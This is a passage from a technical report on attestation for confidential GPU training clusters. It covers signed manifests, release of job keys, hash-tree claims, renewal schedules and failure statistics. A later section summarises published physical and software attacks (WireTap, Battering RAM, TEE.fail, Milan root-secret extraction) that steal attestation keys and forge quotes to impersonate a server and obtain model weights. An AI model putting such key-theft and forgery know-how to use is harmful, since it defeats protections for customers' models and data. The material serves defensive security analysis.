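Contrast links each manifest to the previous one by hash and signs the latest, which makes changes harder to hide. However, an administrator can delete the stored history, so an outside party should keep its own copies. The deployment's owner can prevent any further changes to the manifest by removing the keys that authorise updates. If the owner is under suspicion, the customer or inspector should hold those keys, or every change should require their signature.

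### Releasing the job key

If server 88 fails its checks, the claim about the cluster will record the failure but will not stop the server from taking part. The customer can enforce the result by encrypting the starting weights and training data with a job key, which the membership service arranges for admitted servers to receive. A server that has not passed can download the files but cannot read them.

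*C8s* sets three conditions for releasing a key. The VM's launch measurement must be on the allow-list and its firmware must be recent enough. The container must match the signed list of approved containers. The rules for that key must also permit its release to that combination of VM and container. This lets two companies share hardware without giving either one's software access to the other's key.

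The safer of its two methods hides the job key from the membership service. The service forwards the VM's request, evidence and public key to a program run by the customer, which verifies the evidence independently. That program then encrypts the job key so that only that VM can decrypt it and returns it through the service, so a compromised service would obtain only ciphertext. The other method is for customers whose key-management system cannot encrypt a key for a particular VM. In this method, the service receives the job key unencrypted and passes it on, so anyone who controls the service at that moment can copy it.

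*C8s* decides on each request separately, which is enough for secrecy. A claim about the whole cluster also requires that no server gets the job key until every server in the manifest has passed. This extends Kostal and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule from one VM to the job.

All 1,872 checks would rarely pass at the first attempt, but such a rule becomes practical if each server can retry on its own. At the success rate assumed earlier, 99.9 per cent for each check, a server's 13 pieces of evidence would all pass about 98.7 per cent of the time, so about two of the 144 servers would fail at first. If each of those retried once, the whole cluster would pass about 98 per cent of the time. This assumes that failures are independent, which they would not be during an outage at Intel or NVIDIA. The service should restrict retries to harmless faults such as timeouts.

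Key release has two limits. An admitted VM could send the key to an outsider, so the approved software must prevent this. Withholding the key also does not stop anyone who already has the weights and data. That is unlikely when a customer rents servers, but normal when an inspector examines a company's own training job. The inspector could require the training software to generate a key inside the admitted VMs and encrypt the job's traffic with it. An outside server then could not join the job, but the company could still run a separate one elsewhere.

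### A constructed example with 1,152 GPUs

The following hypothetical example shows how the parts fit together. The membership service also acts as the cluster verifier and runs in a confidential VM on a separate machine without GPUs.

1. *Write the manifest.* The customer and operator sign a cluster manifest with 144 entries. Each entry gives a server's label and the identifiers of its Intel platform, eight GPUs and four switches. The manifest also lists the approved software and minimum firmware versions. At 64 bytes per identifier, its 1,872 identifiers take up about 120 KB.

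2. *Send the challenges.* The customer sends the service a fresh nonce. Richardson and colleagues describe two options when several verifiers are involved, which are to share one nonce or let each verifier use its own. This example does something in between:

   server nonce = SHA-256(customer's nonce, server label, attempt number).

   Every attempt has a different nonce, but the customer can recompute each one and confirm that no server prepared its answer before the request.

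3. *Collect the bundles.* Each VM generates a key pair and gets a report from each of its twelve devices with the server nonce. It puts a hash of the nonce, its public key and the reports into the report data of its quote. The service receives 144 bundles of 13 pieces.

4. *Check each server.* The service first checks that each bundle has a reasonable size and a correct hash, because a hostile server could send an enormous one to overload it. It then checks all 13 signatures and sets of measurements, and the connections between the GPUs and switches.

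5. *Compare the servers.* The service confirms that every manifest entry has exactly one accepted bundle and every bundle has an entry. It also confirms that all 1,872 identifiers are different and belong to the right servers.

6. *Admit the servers.* The service issues 144 certificates, and the customer's program releases the job key to the 144 public keys.

7. *Build a hash tree.* The service hashes each bundle with its server's label, which gives 144 hashes. It joins these in pairs and hashes each pair, carrying any odd one up unchanged, until one hash remains:

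   144 → 72 → 36 → 18 → 9 → 5 → 3 → 2 → 1.

8. *Sign the claim.* The service signs the final hash together with the other fields in the table below. It attaches its own quote, which contains a hash of its signing key.

| Field | Constructed value | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Job identifier | job-118 | Which job the claim is about |
| Manifest | SHA-384 hash of version 3 | Which components the job should have |
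| Components | 144 VMs, 1,152 GPUs, 576 NVSwitches | How many passed |
| Software measurements | Hashes of the VM image, training container and settings | What the VMs loaded |
| Tree root | One SHA-384 hash | Which bundles the service accepted |
| Customer's nonce | 32 random bytes | That the claim answers this request |
| Time of the evidence | 09:00:04 to 09:06:31 UTC | How far apart the servers' answers were |
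| Policy | Version 2, with binding by measured driver and evidence hash | Which rules the service applied |
| Expiry | 10:00 UTC | When the customer must ask again |

The customer first verifies the service's quote and then its signature on the claim. To examine server 17, the customer requests that server's bundle and the neighbouring hash at each of the eight levels, combines them in order, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof takes 8 × 48 = 384 bytes. A proof for any of the last 16 servers needs only five hashes, or 240 bytes, because their branch has no neighbouring hash at three of the levels.

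At this size the tree saves little space, since a plain list of all 144 hashes would need only 6,912 bytes. With 100,000 servers, the list would grow to 4.8 MB, while the proof would grow to only 816 bytes. The tree also lets the service show one bundle without revealing the others. Sun and colleagues recommend giving relying parties no more information than they need, because bundles contain permanent identifiers and reveal how the operator has built its machines.

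### Missing, extra and duplicated components

The tree proves that a bundle was included, but not that the set is complete. The root of a tree of 143 bundles looks just as valid as the root of a tree of 144. The cases below show how much depends on the manifest.

| What happens | Without a manifest | With a manifest that lists identities |
|---|---|---|
| Server 88 sends no bundle | Missed | Caught: its entry has no bundle |
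| A 145th server with approved software sends a bundle | Missed, and the service admits it | Caught: it has no entry |
| A 145th server tries to join without sending evidence | Missed, but it gets no certificate or job key | The same |
| A GPU in server 52 also answers for server 17 | Caught only by comparing identifiers across servers | Caught: server 17's entry names another GPU |
| A spare GPU answers for server 17, and the manifest names the spare | Missed | Missed: only proof of binding can catch it |

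When server 88 is missing, the service withholds the job key and the operator has to find out why. The most likely cause is an ordinary fault. The customer and operator can agree to sign a smaller manifest for 143 servers, but the service must not reduce the manifest automatically. If it did, the operator could keep any server out of the claim by unplugging it during the checks.

A hierarchy of verifiers can miss the duplicated GPU. Suppose nine verifiers each check 16 servers. Servers 17 and 52 fall into different groups, so each group's verifier counts 128 different GPU identifiers and reports a pass. If the lead verifier receives only the nine passes, it cannot detect that the cluster has 1,151 different GPUs instead of 1,152. The partial results must include the identifiers. A repeated identifier can also have a harmless cause, such as a retry that left two bundles from one server, so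 the service should keep only the latest attempt under each label before it counts.

The spare GPU is the hardest case because all the lists match. All 1,152 identifiers are different, each one appears in the right entry, and the spare is a genuine GPU in confidential mode. Somebody recorded the wrong card's identifier in the manifest before the job began. Reading the identifiers at the machines would prevent this, as long as the person reading them does not work for a dishonest owner. Otherwise the verifier has to depend on the measured driver in server 17.

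## Keeping the claim true while the job runs

The cluster claim in the constructed example expires at 10:00, about an hour after the servers produced their evidence. If the training job lasts 90 days, the membership service has to renew an hourly claim 2,160 times. During the job, GPUs will fail, operators will install updates, and Intel or NVIDIA may revoke certificates.

### Which changes need fresh evidence

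Each change below can make an earlier result wrong, but a verifier does not have to contact the server to discover all of them.

| Change | Where it shows | Fresh evidence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A technician replaces a GPU | A new GPU identifier | Yes |
| The VM restarts | A new public key in the report data | Yes |
| The operator updates firmware | New version numbers or measurements | Yes |
| The maker revokes a certificate | The maker's revocation data | No |
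| Somebody publishes a security flaw | The maker's list of safe patch levels | No |

A service that runs its own verifier can catch revocations and new flaws by keeping each server's last evidence and checking it again whenever the manufacturers publish new data. Intel's verification service always uses Intel's latest patch data, according to Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026). A server's status can therefore change from "UpToDate" to "OutOfDate" even if the server has not changed. Another status, "SWHardeningNeeded", means that the firmware is current but software in the VM has to work around a flaw, which requires a new VM image with new reference values.

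A restart is easy to miss because the VM has the same measurements afterwards. But it wipes the VM's private key from memory, so the service should check for the same public key at every renewal and treat a VM with a different one as a new member. This works only if the approved software never saves the private key to disk and the VM cannot move to another machine. Intel allows some VMs to migrate while running, so the token's `tdx_is_migratable` field should be false for this job.

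NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires operators to update reference values before they release production keys to a system with new firmware or drivers. For a new VM image, they must also keep the old values in case they need to roll back. Those old values should stay off the active allow-list, or an owner could return to a version with a known flaw. After a change to the verifier, NVIDIA requires tests with both good and bad evidence, since a verifier that accepted everything would pass a test with only good evidence.

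Updating 144 AMD servers would also require the verifier to fetch at least 144 new certificates, none of them in its cache, because each chip's signing key changes with its firmware.

### The load of one round

One round of composite attestation takes 144 requests to Intel, or 288 if the client asks for a nonce before each one. Intel (2025) allows 1,000 requests per five minutes, enough for about three rounds with nonces. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with the same kind of server would need 25,000 requests, which would take just over two hours at that limit.

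A client that exceeds the limit may receive the error "429 Too Many Requests". Immediate retries would worsen the congestion, so each server should wait a random time that increases with each retry. Intel also limits each request to 500 KB. Intel documents its composite service only for VMs and GPUs, so the switches need separate requests to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's service accepts several switches in one request, so this adds 144 requests.

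Each GPU in Intel's sample token has three certificate chains: one for its own report, one for the driver manifest and one for the VBIOS manifest. That makes 3,456 chains for the job, but most of the manifest chains are copies. If all the GPUs have the same driver and VBIOS, a verifier with a cache needs to check only

1,152 + 1 + 1 = 1,154 different chains.

The certificate chains also expire at different times. In Intel's sample, the GPUs' chains expire in the year 9999, but the manifest certificates expire in October and December 2027. A job that ran past those dates could fail its checks even if no server was at fault.

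Few speed measurements have been published, and none covers a cluster like this one. *CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a 24 per cent improvement in attestation efficiency for a prototype that combines evidence from an AMD confidential VM and a TPM, without GPUs. In its design, the cluster owner's certificate authority authenticates each machine at registration, so verifiers can check the machine's signatures without going through the maker's certificate chain. A GPU cluster could save work in the same way, but its verifier would still have to check for revocations.

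Producing evidence can also be a bottleneck on shared AMD servers, where all the VMs depend on the same Secure Processor. A proposed Linux patch, *Add SEV-SNP guest request throttling* (2025), limits how often each VM can send it requests. In the patch's tests, a VM typically started in 220 milliseconds, give or take 50, while other VMs requested attestation continuously. The example job has only one VM per server, so its VMs would not compete for the Secure Processor.

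### Caches, local verifiers and outages

A local verifier, such as the one in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, still depends on NVIDIA for manifests and certificate status, so it fails without an internet connection. NVIDIA offers a separate product, Trust Outpost, for sites without a connection and for very large clusters. It runs on the customer's premises and stores both kinds of data, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, but customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it.

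Every cache delays the discovery of a revocation. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes software that stores a certificate's status until the operator's time limit or the update time in the reply, whichever comes first. In a sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the update time is 24 hours later.

Suppose NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate just after the membership service has stored such a reply. The GPU's server can renew its six-hour membership certificate just before the reply expires, and stay in the job for almost 30 hours after the revocation. Caching replies for at most one hour would cut this to about seven hours. Stored replies also contain old nonces, so operators should test whether their policy accepts them.

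NVIDIA's manifest service gives no caching instructions, as an Internet Engineering Task Force wiki page notes, so each client chooses how long to cache a manifest. For offline checks of AMD processors, Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes a default limit of 24 hours on a stored revocation list, after which someone has to load a new one by hand. The software rejects a list older than the stored one, which prevents an attacker from bringing back a list that lacks a recent revocation.

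Intel's documentation explains how a delay or outage at NVIDIA affects attestation but gives no outage history. A 2023 partner brief from Noname Security advertised 99.95 per cent uptime for Intel's service. That figure is old and promotional, but it would allow about 65 minutes of downtime in 90 days. If servers renew six-hour certificates after three hours, an outage of that length would stop new servers from joining the job without removing those already in it. A claim that depends on five-minute tokens would lapse within five minutes.

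Some interruptions come from changes to the service rather than failures. Since August 2025, NVIDIA has slowed requests that lack an access key, and its terms for the research and development tier do not allow production use. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, manifests with certificates on hold stopped passing by default after a change in December 2024. NVIDIA uses that status for pre-release drivers, so a cluster running one could pass one day and fail the next. In August 2025, NVIDIA also changed the header that carries the access key, so existing clients needed an update.

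### One failure among 1,872 checks

If each check passes independently with probability p, the whole cluster passes with probability

P = p^1,872.

| Each check passes | Average failures per round | All pass at first | All pass after each failed server retries once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9 | 15% | 98% |
| 99.99% | 0.19 | 83% | 99.98% |
| 99.999% | 0.02 | 98% | Over 99.99% |

For the cluster to pass on the first attempt 99 per cent of the time, no more than about one check in 186,000 could fail. A larger cluster, with 100,000 GPUs in servers of the same kind, would need 162,500 checks. If each check passed 99.99 per cent of the time, they would all pass in about one of every 11 million attempts.

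Kostal and colleagues deliberately chose the all-or-nothing rule and do not try to represent partial trust. The rule causes little trouble for one VM with eight GPUs. If each of the nine checks passes 99.99 per cent of the time, all nine pass 99.9 per cent of the time.

Even without an outage, real failures are not independent, because faulty machines tend to fail repeatedly. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 63-server training cluster in which three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. If attestation failures are similarly concentrated on a few machines, more rounds will pass than the table suggests for the same average failure rate, but retries will help less. Lablup also studied 12 series of automatic training restarts, totaling 73 attempts, and only a third of the series succeeded. Those were not attestation retries,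 but they show why a service needs to limit the number of attempts.

A retry does not change what the claim means if the server meets the same rules with a new nonce. But it gives a dishonest owner time to put approved software back on a server that failed, so the claim should record failed attempts and their causes, and the service should keep the rejected evidence.

Quarantine means removing a server that fails a check from the job until someone has found the cause. The next claim then covers fewer servers, or a spare in place of the failed one. This keeps the claim exact, but if somebody tampered with the server after its last successful check, it may already have disclosed the model. The service should mark the period since that check as uncertain and have the remaining servers agree on new network keys.

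A threshold changes the claim much more. If 99 per cent of checks were enough, the cluster could pass with 18 failures. Each server has 13 pieces of evidence, so one server could be completely unverified. In data-parallel training that server has a full copy of the model, so a pass would no longer be evidence that the model is secret. It could still support a rough count of the hardware, since at least 1,134 of the 1,152 GPUs would have passed.

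### How often a job needs replacement hardware

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta: 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs, and one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Lablup's smaller, newer cluster of 504 B200s had 17 failures in 55 days.

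| Basis for the estimate | Expected in 90 days on 1,152 GPUs | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 49 | 1.8 days |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | 30 | 3.0 days |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | 83 | 1.1 days |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 64 | 1.4 days |

These estimates assume that failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs or servers. The studies also define failure differently, so the range is more useful than any single figure.

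Many interruptions do not require new hardware. In Salpekar and colleagues' list of causes, faults in the GPUs' memory, computing units or cooling contacts account for 214 of 678 interruptions, or 32 per cent. Applying that share to the estimates above gives roughly 10 to 26 GPU faults in 90 days. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives an average of 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures for most commodity GPUs, which would mean 25 to 31 faults over the same period. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM and says many cases need vendor repair. If those percentages refer to servers, the job would lose 9 to 22 servers in 90 days. An operator should therefore plan to admit a replacement about once or twice a week.

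Network faults also interrupt the job, but they don't change the manifest. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that assumes each network link fails once every five years. At that rate, with one link per GPU, the job would lose a link about every 38 hours. Replacing a cable may stop training for a while, but it requires no new evidence if the VMs encrypt their network traffic.

The remedy for a GPU fault also determines whether the server has to attest again. Lablup sorts error codes from NVIDIA's driver by whether the fault needs a program restart, a GPU reset or a server reboot. Restarting a program leaves the VM and its encryption keys in place. A reset wipes the GPU's keys, and a reboot ends the VM, so both require new evidence. At least 8 of Lablup's 17 failures had error codes that call for a reset or reboot.

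### Admitting a replacement

Lablup's cluster had 3 spare servers for 60 in use. The same proportion would give the example job 7 spares. The manifest can list them in advance, with the rule that exactly 144 of the 151 servers may be active. If the spares are also attested in advance, recovery doesn't have to wait for attestation. Salpekar and colleagues found that requesting a new set of machines could take up to five minutes, and that keeping a few GPUs on standby greatly reduced that delay.

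A replacement then takes four steps.

1. The service cancels the failed server's membership and tells the other servers to refuse its connections. Waiting for its certificate to expire could leave it connected for hours.

2. The spare answers a fresh nonce, and the service compares all 13 pieces of evidence with the spare's manifest entry.

3. The customer's program releases the job key to the spare, and all active servers agree on new network keys.

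4. Training resumes from the last checkpoint. The service signs a new claim that contains the hash of the previous one, so that the claims form a history of who took part.

Some training software keeps the rest of a job running when a server fails. Salpekar and colleagues divide the job into replicas that can train independently between gradient exchanges, so a failure stops only the replica that server belongs to. At about 100,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent. Because the number of active servers changes during the job, a claim about the whole run needs a record of which servers took part and when, as well as a final list.

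If a technician installs a new GPU while repairing a server, somebody has to add its identifier to the manifest, and both signatories must approve the change. Even if the server keeps its original GPU, that GPU's measurements can change. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, and older drivers in the 550 series treat the resulting measurements as a mismatch. NVIDIA says this is not a security problem and recommends driver 550.127.05 or later. Memory faults were the most common cause of interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' list, so operators with old drivers could easily run into this problem.

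Attestation does not test whether a GPU calculates correctly, so a GPU that produces invalid numbers or silently corrupts data could pass every check in its token. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by these errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days. They found such servers by running the same training steps repeatedly and comparing the results.

### Choosing a schedule

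NVFlare's *Confidential Computing* describes software for training across several organisations. Each site creates a token at start-up and presents it when registering. *C8s* renews certificates within hours, and Patidar and colleagues repeat attestation about every 72 minutes. Intel's sample token lasts five minutes, which suggests a much stricter schedule.

| Schedule | Server checks per day | Greatest age of the evidence |
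|---|---|---|
| At start-up only | None after the first 144 | 90 days |
| Every 6 hours | 576 | 6 hours |
| Every 72 minutes | 2,880 | 72 minutes |
| Every 5 minutes | 41,472 | 5 minutes |

More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If each piece of evidence passes 99.99 per cent of the time, about 49 rounds a day would include at least one failure on the five-minute schedule, compared with 3 or 4 on the 72-minute schedule. For most training jobs, a check every hour or so is probably enough, plus one after any restart, reset or repair. If the owner is under suspicion, the verifier should choose the times at random, because the owner could predict the gaps between checks on a fixed schedule.

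### The gap between check and use

Something can change after a server produces its evidence and before it uses the data, however short the interval. The hardware limits what an attacker can gain from this. A restarted VM has to attest again to get its keys back. A replacement GPU lacks the old one's session keys, and an approved driver can check the new GPU before sending it any data.

Measurements do not reveal an attack on a program that is already running, so checking every five minutes would catch no more of these attacks than checking every six hours. The defences are to keep the approved software small, to patch it promptly and to prevent administrators from logging in to the VM.

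The approved software should also report every new GPU session. Otherwise, an owner could pause the VM between checks, reset its GPUs, use them for other work and return them before the next challenge. The customer's data would stay secret, but the claim that the GPUs ran the declared job throughout would be false.

### Symptoms, causes and responses

Some responses below require changing software in the VM. If the image is read-only, this means building and approving a new image, because a VM repaired while running would no longer match the reference values. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Guide* is the source for the driver and switch faults.

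| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All servers time out together | Outage at Intel or NVIDIA, or a network fault | Keep current members until their certificates expire, admit nobody new, and retry with growing delays |
| "429 Too Many Requests" | Too many requests at once | Spread the requests out |
| The nonce expires before a result arrives | Slow verification service | Collect new evidence with a new nonce |
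| A GPU's measurements fail after a memory repair | An old 550-series driver | Confirm the repair, update the driver and attest again |
| A GPU's measurements fail with no recorded repair or update | Unapproved firmware, or an update nobody recorded | Quarantine the server and investigate before any retry |
| The driver manifest's certificate is on hold | Pre-release driver | Install a released driver, and do not allow an exception in production |
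| Many servers become "OutOfDate" together | Intel has published new patch requirements | Start the agreed deadline for updates, or stop at once if the flaw threatens the job |
| A GPU or switch is missing | The device has dropped off the PCIe bus | Reboot and attest the whole server again, and replace the device if it happens repeatedly |
| The call that initialises NVIDIA's management library times out | Faulty driver or Fabric Manager installation | Reinstall both |
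| Warning `NSCQ_RC_WARNING_RDT_INIT_FAILURE` | The switch driver does not match the GPU driver | Install the matching version |
| A VM presents a new public key | The VM has restarted | Treat it as a new member and find out why it restarted |
| A GPU identifier is not in the manifest | Unrecorded replacement, or substitution | Quarantine the server until somebody independent has read the identifier at the machine |
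| A signature is invalid or a device certificate is revoked | Altered evidence, a verifier error or a device the maker no longer trusts | Remove the server, replace the network keys and do not override the result |
| All checks pass but training produces invalid numbers | Faulty calculation or a software bug | Repeat the same steps on each suspected server and compare the results |

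## Physical attacks, stolen attestation keys and proof of location

Every check described so far assumes that signing keys never leave the hardware. In autumn 2025, researchers extracted these keys from Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. An attacker with one of these keys can sign a valid quote for a confidential VM that does not exist.

### Four attacks on server processors

Three of the four attacks below use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. The fourth uses only software. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An attacker watching the connection cannot decrypt the traffic, but can recognise repeated values and sometimes infer a secret from them. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a major root cause of both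 TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

| Attack | Target | Access and cost | What the researchers obtained | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical access, under $1,000, under 45 minutes | The quoting enclave's signing key | Forged SGX quotes pass |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Physical access, under €50 | Access to protected memory | A valid report no longer shows that memory is safe |
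| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system, under $1,000 | Intel's certification key, and application keys inside an AMD VM | Forged Intel quotes pass, and a genuine AMD report can describe a VM that leaks its keys |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, 2026 | AMD's EPYC Milan processors | Control of the host and its stored firmware | The secret from which the chip derives its signing keys | Forged reports pass for any firmware version |

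SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes an interposer made from readily available second-hand electronics, and Keysight (2025) notes that neither WireTap nor Battering RAM needs a software bug or an exotic laboratory. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the attack leaves no trace.

WireTap and Battering RAM do not work against the example job's TDX servers, because these have newer processors with DDR5 memory, but TEE.fail does. Chuang and colleagues used it to extract the provisioning certification key (PCK) from a machine that Intel's data rated "UpToDate", the best status. Earlier work had put the cost of such a memory tap at about $170,000. The attack would fit into a routine repair, since it takes about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain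 company Ritual, or three minutes according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

Protecting the attestation keys would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also read an application's private key directly out of an SGX enclave, and signing keys out of a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Those processors offered ciphertext hiding, an AMD feature that keeps the host from reading encrypted memory, but it does not protect the wires between the processor and memory. In the example job, an owner could copy the private key behind server 17's membership certificate this way. An impostor could then join the network as server 17, even though all of server 17's evidence would be true.

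The Milan attack needs no access to the motherboard. An AMD chip derives the key for firmware version v by hashing a root secret repeatedly:

seed for version v = root secret, hashed 255 − v times.

Hashing is one-way, so someone who steals the seed for an old version cannot compute the seed for a newer one, but the root secret yields the seeds for every version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan processors using only software. Anyone who has it can sign a report for whatever minimum version the verifier requires. The VLEK, the key AMD issues to cloud providers, may also be at risk because AMD uses the chip's own key to protect its delivery. Milan is several years old, but NVIDIA still lists it as a host for confidential containers.

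### What one stolen key does to the cluster claim

If the owner of the example cluster steals the PCK of server 17, they can choose every measurement in a quote, clear the debug flag, insert the current nonce and add a hash of any GPU evidence. They still cannot change the platform's identity, because Intel's certificate for the PCK identifies one platform.

| Part of the claim | Evidence about server 17's VM | Evidence about its GPUs |
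|---|---|---|
| Components are genuine | Fails: there may be no confidential VM | Still shows genuine GPUs |
| Right mode and firmware | Fails | Still holds for those GPUs, wherever they are |
| Components belong together | Fails | Cannot repair the gap |
| Nobody else can read the data | Fails | Fails, because the owner can hold the driver's keys |
| Declared software | Fails | Never covered the program on the GPU |
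| All of it holds now | Fails: the thief can sign any nonce | Shows that the GPUs signed recently |

GPU evidence is therefore still of some use for counting GPUs. The owner cannot invent a GPU, so 1,152 valid reports with different identifiers still require 1,152 genuine chips. But the evidence does not reliably show what those chips are computing or who can read the results, which is why Chuang and colleagues' borrowed GPU attestation, described earlier, worked. TDISP would not fix the binding either, because the security manager's statement about the link reaches a remote verifier under the VM's quote.

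How far the damage spreads depends on how the membership service admits servers.

| Rule for admission | What one stolen Intel key allows |
|---|---|
| Approved software only | Any number of false servers, run from anywhere |
| Approved software, with no platform admitted twice | One false server |
| A manifest of platform identities, with a key stolen from an unlisted machine | Nothing |
| A manifest of platform identities, with a key stolen from server 17 | A false server 17 |

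The manifest protects against outsiders, who could otherwise buy a used server and take their time extracting its key, but it does very little against the owner, who needs to extract the key from only one of the 144 listed machines.

One false server is enough to expose the model. Once it passes its checks, the customer's program encrypts the job key to a public key that the owner controls, so the owner can decrypt the starting weights and the training data. The false server also takes part in the training, so the owner gets every later version of the weights too. Splitting the model between servers, with a separate key for each part, would limit the loss to a few layers and the activations that pass through them. Using a separate key for each server's share of the training data would similarly limit the loss of data, but it wouldn't protect the weights in the example job.

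This has already happened on a smaller scale. Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private data, gives all its servers the same master secret. WireTap used a forged attestation to join its test network and obtain that secret. Chuang and colleagues then showed that they could reach the network's master key through a single enclave without forging anything.

The membership service is an even better target. It runs in a confidential VM, so an attacker who stole the host machine's PCK could impersonate the service and sign a cluster claim that falsely reports 144 valid servers. The customer should keep that machine on its own premises and use its own program to check each server's evidence before releasing a key.

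### "Out of scope", and the owner's reply

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. Academic designs often adopt this exclusion. *PAL*M*, for example, excludes memory interposers and swapped GPUs from its threat model.

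The exclusion matches what the manufacturers promised, and it works fairly well for customers of a large cloud provider. Such an attack would be hard to hide there, since someone has to bring in the equipment, get past guards and install it on a working server. However, KU Leuven researchers name maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible means of access, and the risk grows with the number of servers a job uses. If an insider had tampered with one server in every thousand, a job on 144 randomly chosen servers would have about a 13 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

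An owner under suspicion faces none of those obstacles. It controls the building, the machines and the operating system, and has as much time as it wants to extract the attestation keys before the job begins. Intel's threat model excludes the physical access that such an owner has, so a claim that depends on that model cannot settle a dispute about the owner.

AMD's response to the software attack on Milan is harder to defend. In the reply that Shen and Qin reproduce, AMD says no action is necessary because the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed. But AMD designed its versioned keys to stop an old flaw from compromising newer firmware, and the attack defeats that design without physical access.

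### Revoking a stolen key

Once someone discovers that a PCK has been stolen, Intel can revoke its certificate, and verifiers will reject the key after they load the new revocation list. The theft is hard to detect because the forged quotes verify normally and the owner who stole the key will not report it.

Patch levels partly limit how long a stolen key is useful if the theft goes undiscovered. Quotes signed with the key should count as "OutOfDate" after Intel's next security update, so a strict verifier would accept the key for about six months. But an owner who still has access can steal the next key. On Milan, updates don't help, because the thief can derive the key for every version.

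A factory reset gives an Intel server a new platform identity. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, ownership endorsements for the old identity then stop matching, so quotes forged under it fail. Resetting a used server on arrival is a sensible precaution, since a previous owner may have kept its key. The manifest then needs the new identity, and the verifier has to reject the old one. It is less clear how recovery works in practice. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a user named Elod asked Intel which recovery steps it supports, how long they take and when verifiers would begin to reject the compromised key.

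On Milan processors, the root secret is stored in fuses inside the chip. The safest course is to exclude these processors from any manifest where their owner might be an attacker.

Sakurai proposes letting the organisation that manages a machine revoke it directly, without waiting for the manufacturer. An honest operator could then respond faster. If the operator is under suspicion, the customer or inspector should hold this power.

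Revocation cannot recover data that has already leaked. Removing the server and replacing the network keys protects only later traffic, so the customer should assume that the thief has the weights as they were on the server's last day in the job.

### Better memory encryption, and seals

The lasting remedy for bus attacks is to make the ciphertext different on every write, even when the data and address are the same. Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers did this by changing an input to the encryption each time, but they protected at most 512 MB. Intel dropped the method for servers, where the protected memory can reach 1 TB. It has told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in current chips.

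Intel describes a TDX integrity mode that stores a 29-bit check value with the encrypted memory so that the processor can detect altered data. This should make tampering harder, but it does not stop an attack like TEE.fail, which only reads the traffic, because equal data can still produce equal ciphertext. Preventing replay also requires freshness, usually a counter that stops an attacker from restoring old data with its old, correct check value.

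Hopper GPUs leave their memory unencrypted because encryption would slow every read of the model's weights (*CloakLM*, 2026), so they rely on the chip package to keep out physical attackers. The package is much harder to get into than a memory slot, but the interposer results are a reason not to treat that difficulty as proof of security.

Tamper-evident enclosures reveal an attack rather than prevent it. *Proof of Cloud* suggests that an independent authority could vouch for privately owned servers by combining attestation with such enclosures and records from intrusion sensors. This is reasonable because an interposer has to be installed inside the server, and a broken seal remains after the 15-minute attack is over. However, there is much less evidence for this defense than for the attacks themselves. The paper does not test any enclosure against someone installing an interposer, or against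 an owner with months to learn how to copy the seal.

### Who vouches for the location

If the hardware cannot resist an attacker with physical access, a verifier can instead check who has that access. Several schemes do this by adding a signature from the organisation that manages the machine.

Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares the platform identity in that statement with the one in the quote's certificate. Sakurai's TEE Anchor works similarly but also covers AMD and Arm processors. The organisation reads each processor's permanent identifier, or chip ID, and issues an ordinary certificate for it. In Sakurai's tests the extra check took about 5 milliseconds per server on TDX, so 144 checks in a row would add less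 than a second. (The Arm test used an emulator, because no production hardware was available.)

These schemes work well against keys stolen elsewhere, because a thief can forge everything in a quote except the manufacturer's certificate, which ties the key to its original chip. The verifier should take the chip ID from that certificate, since a forged AMD report can contain any ID.

| Scheme | Who vouches | Hardware covered | Main limit |
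|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD | The certificate names the provider, not the chip |
| Intel's POE | The platform's owner | Intel | The owner may lie |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | The organisation may lie |
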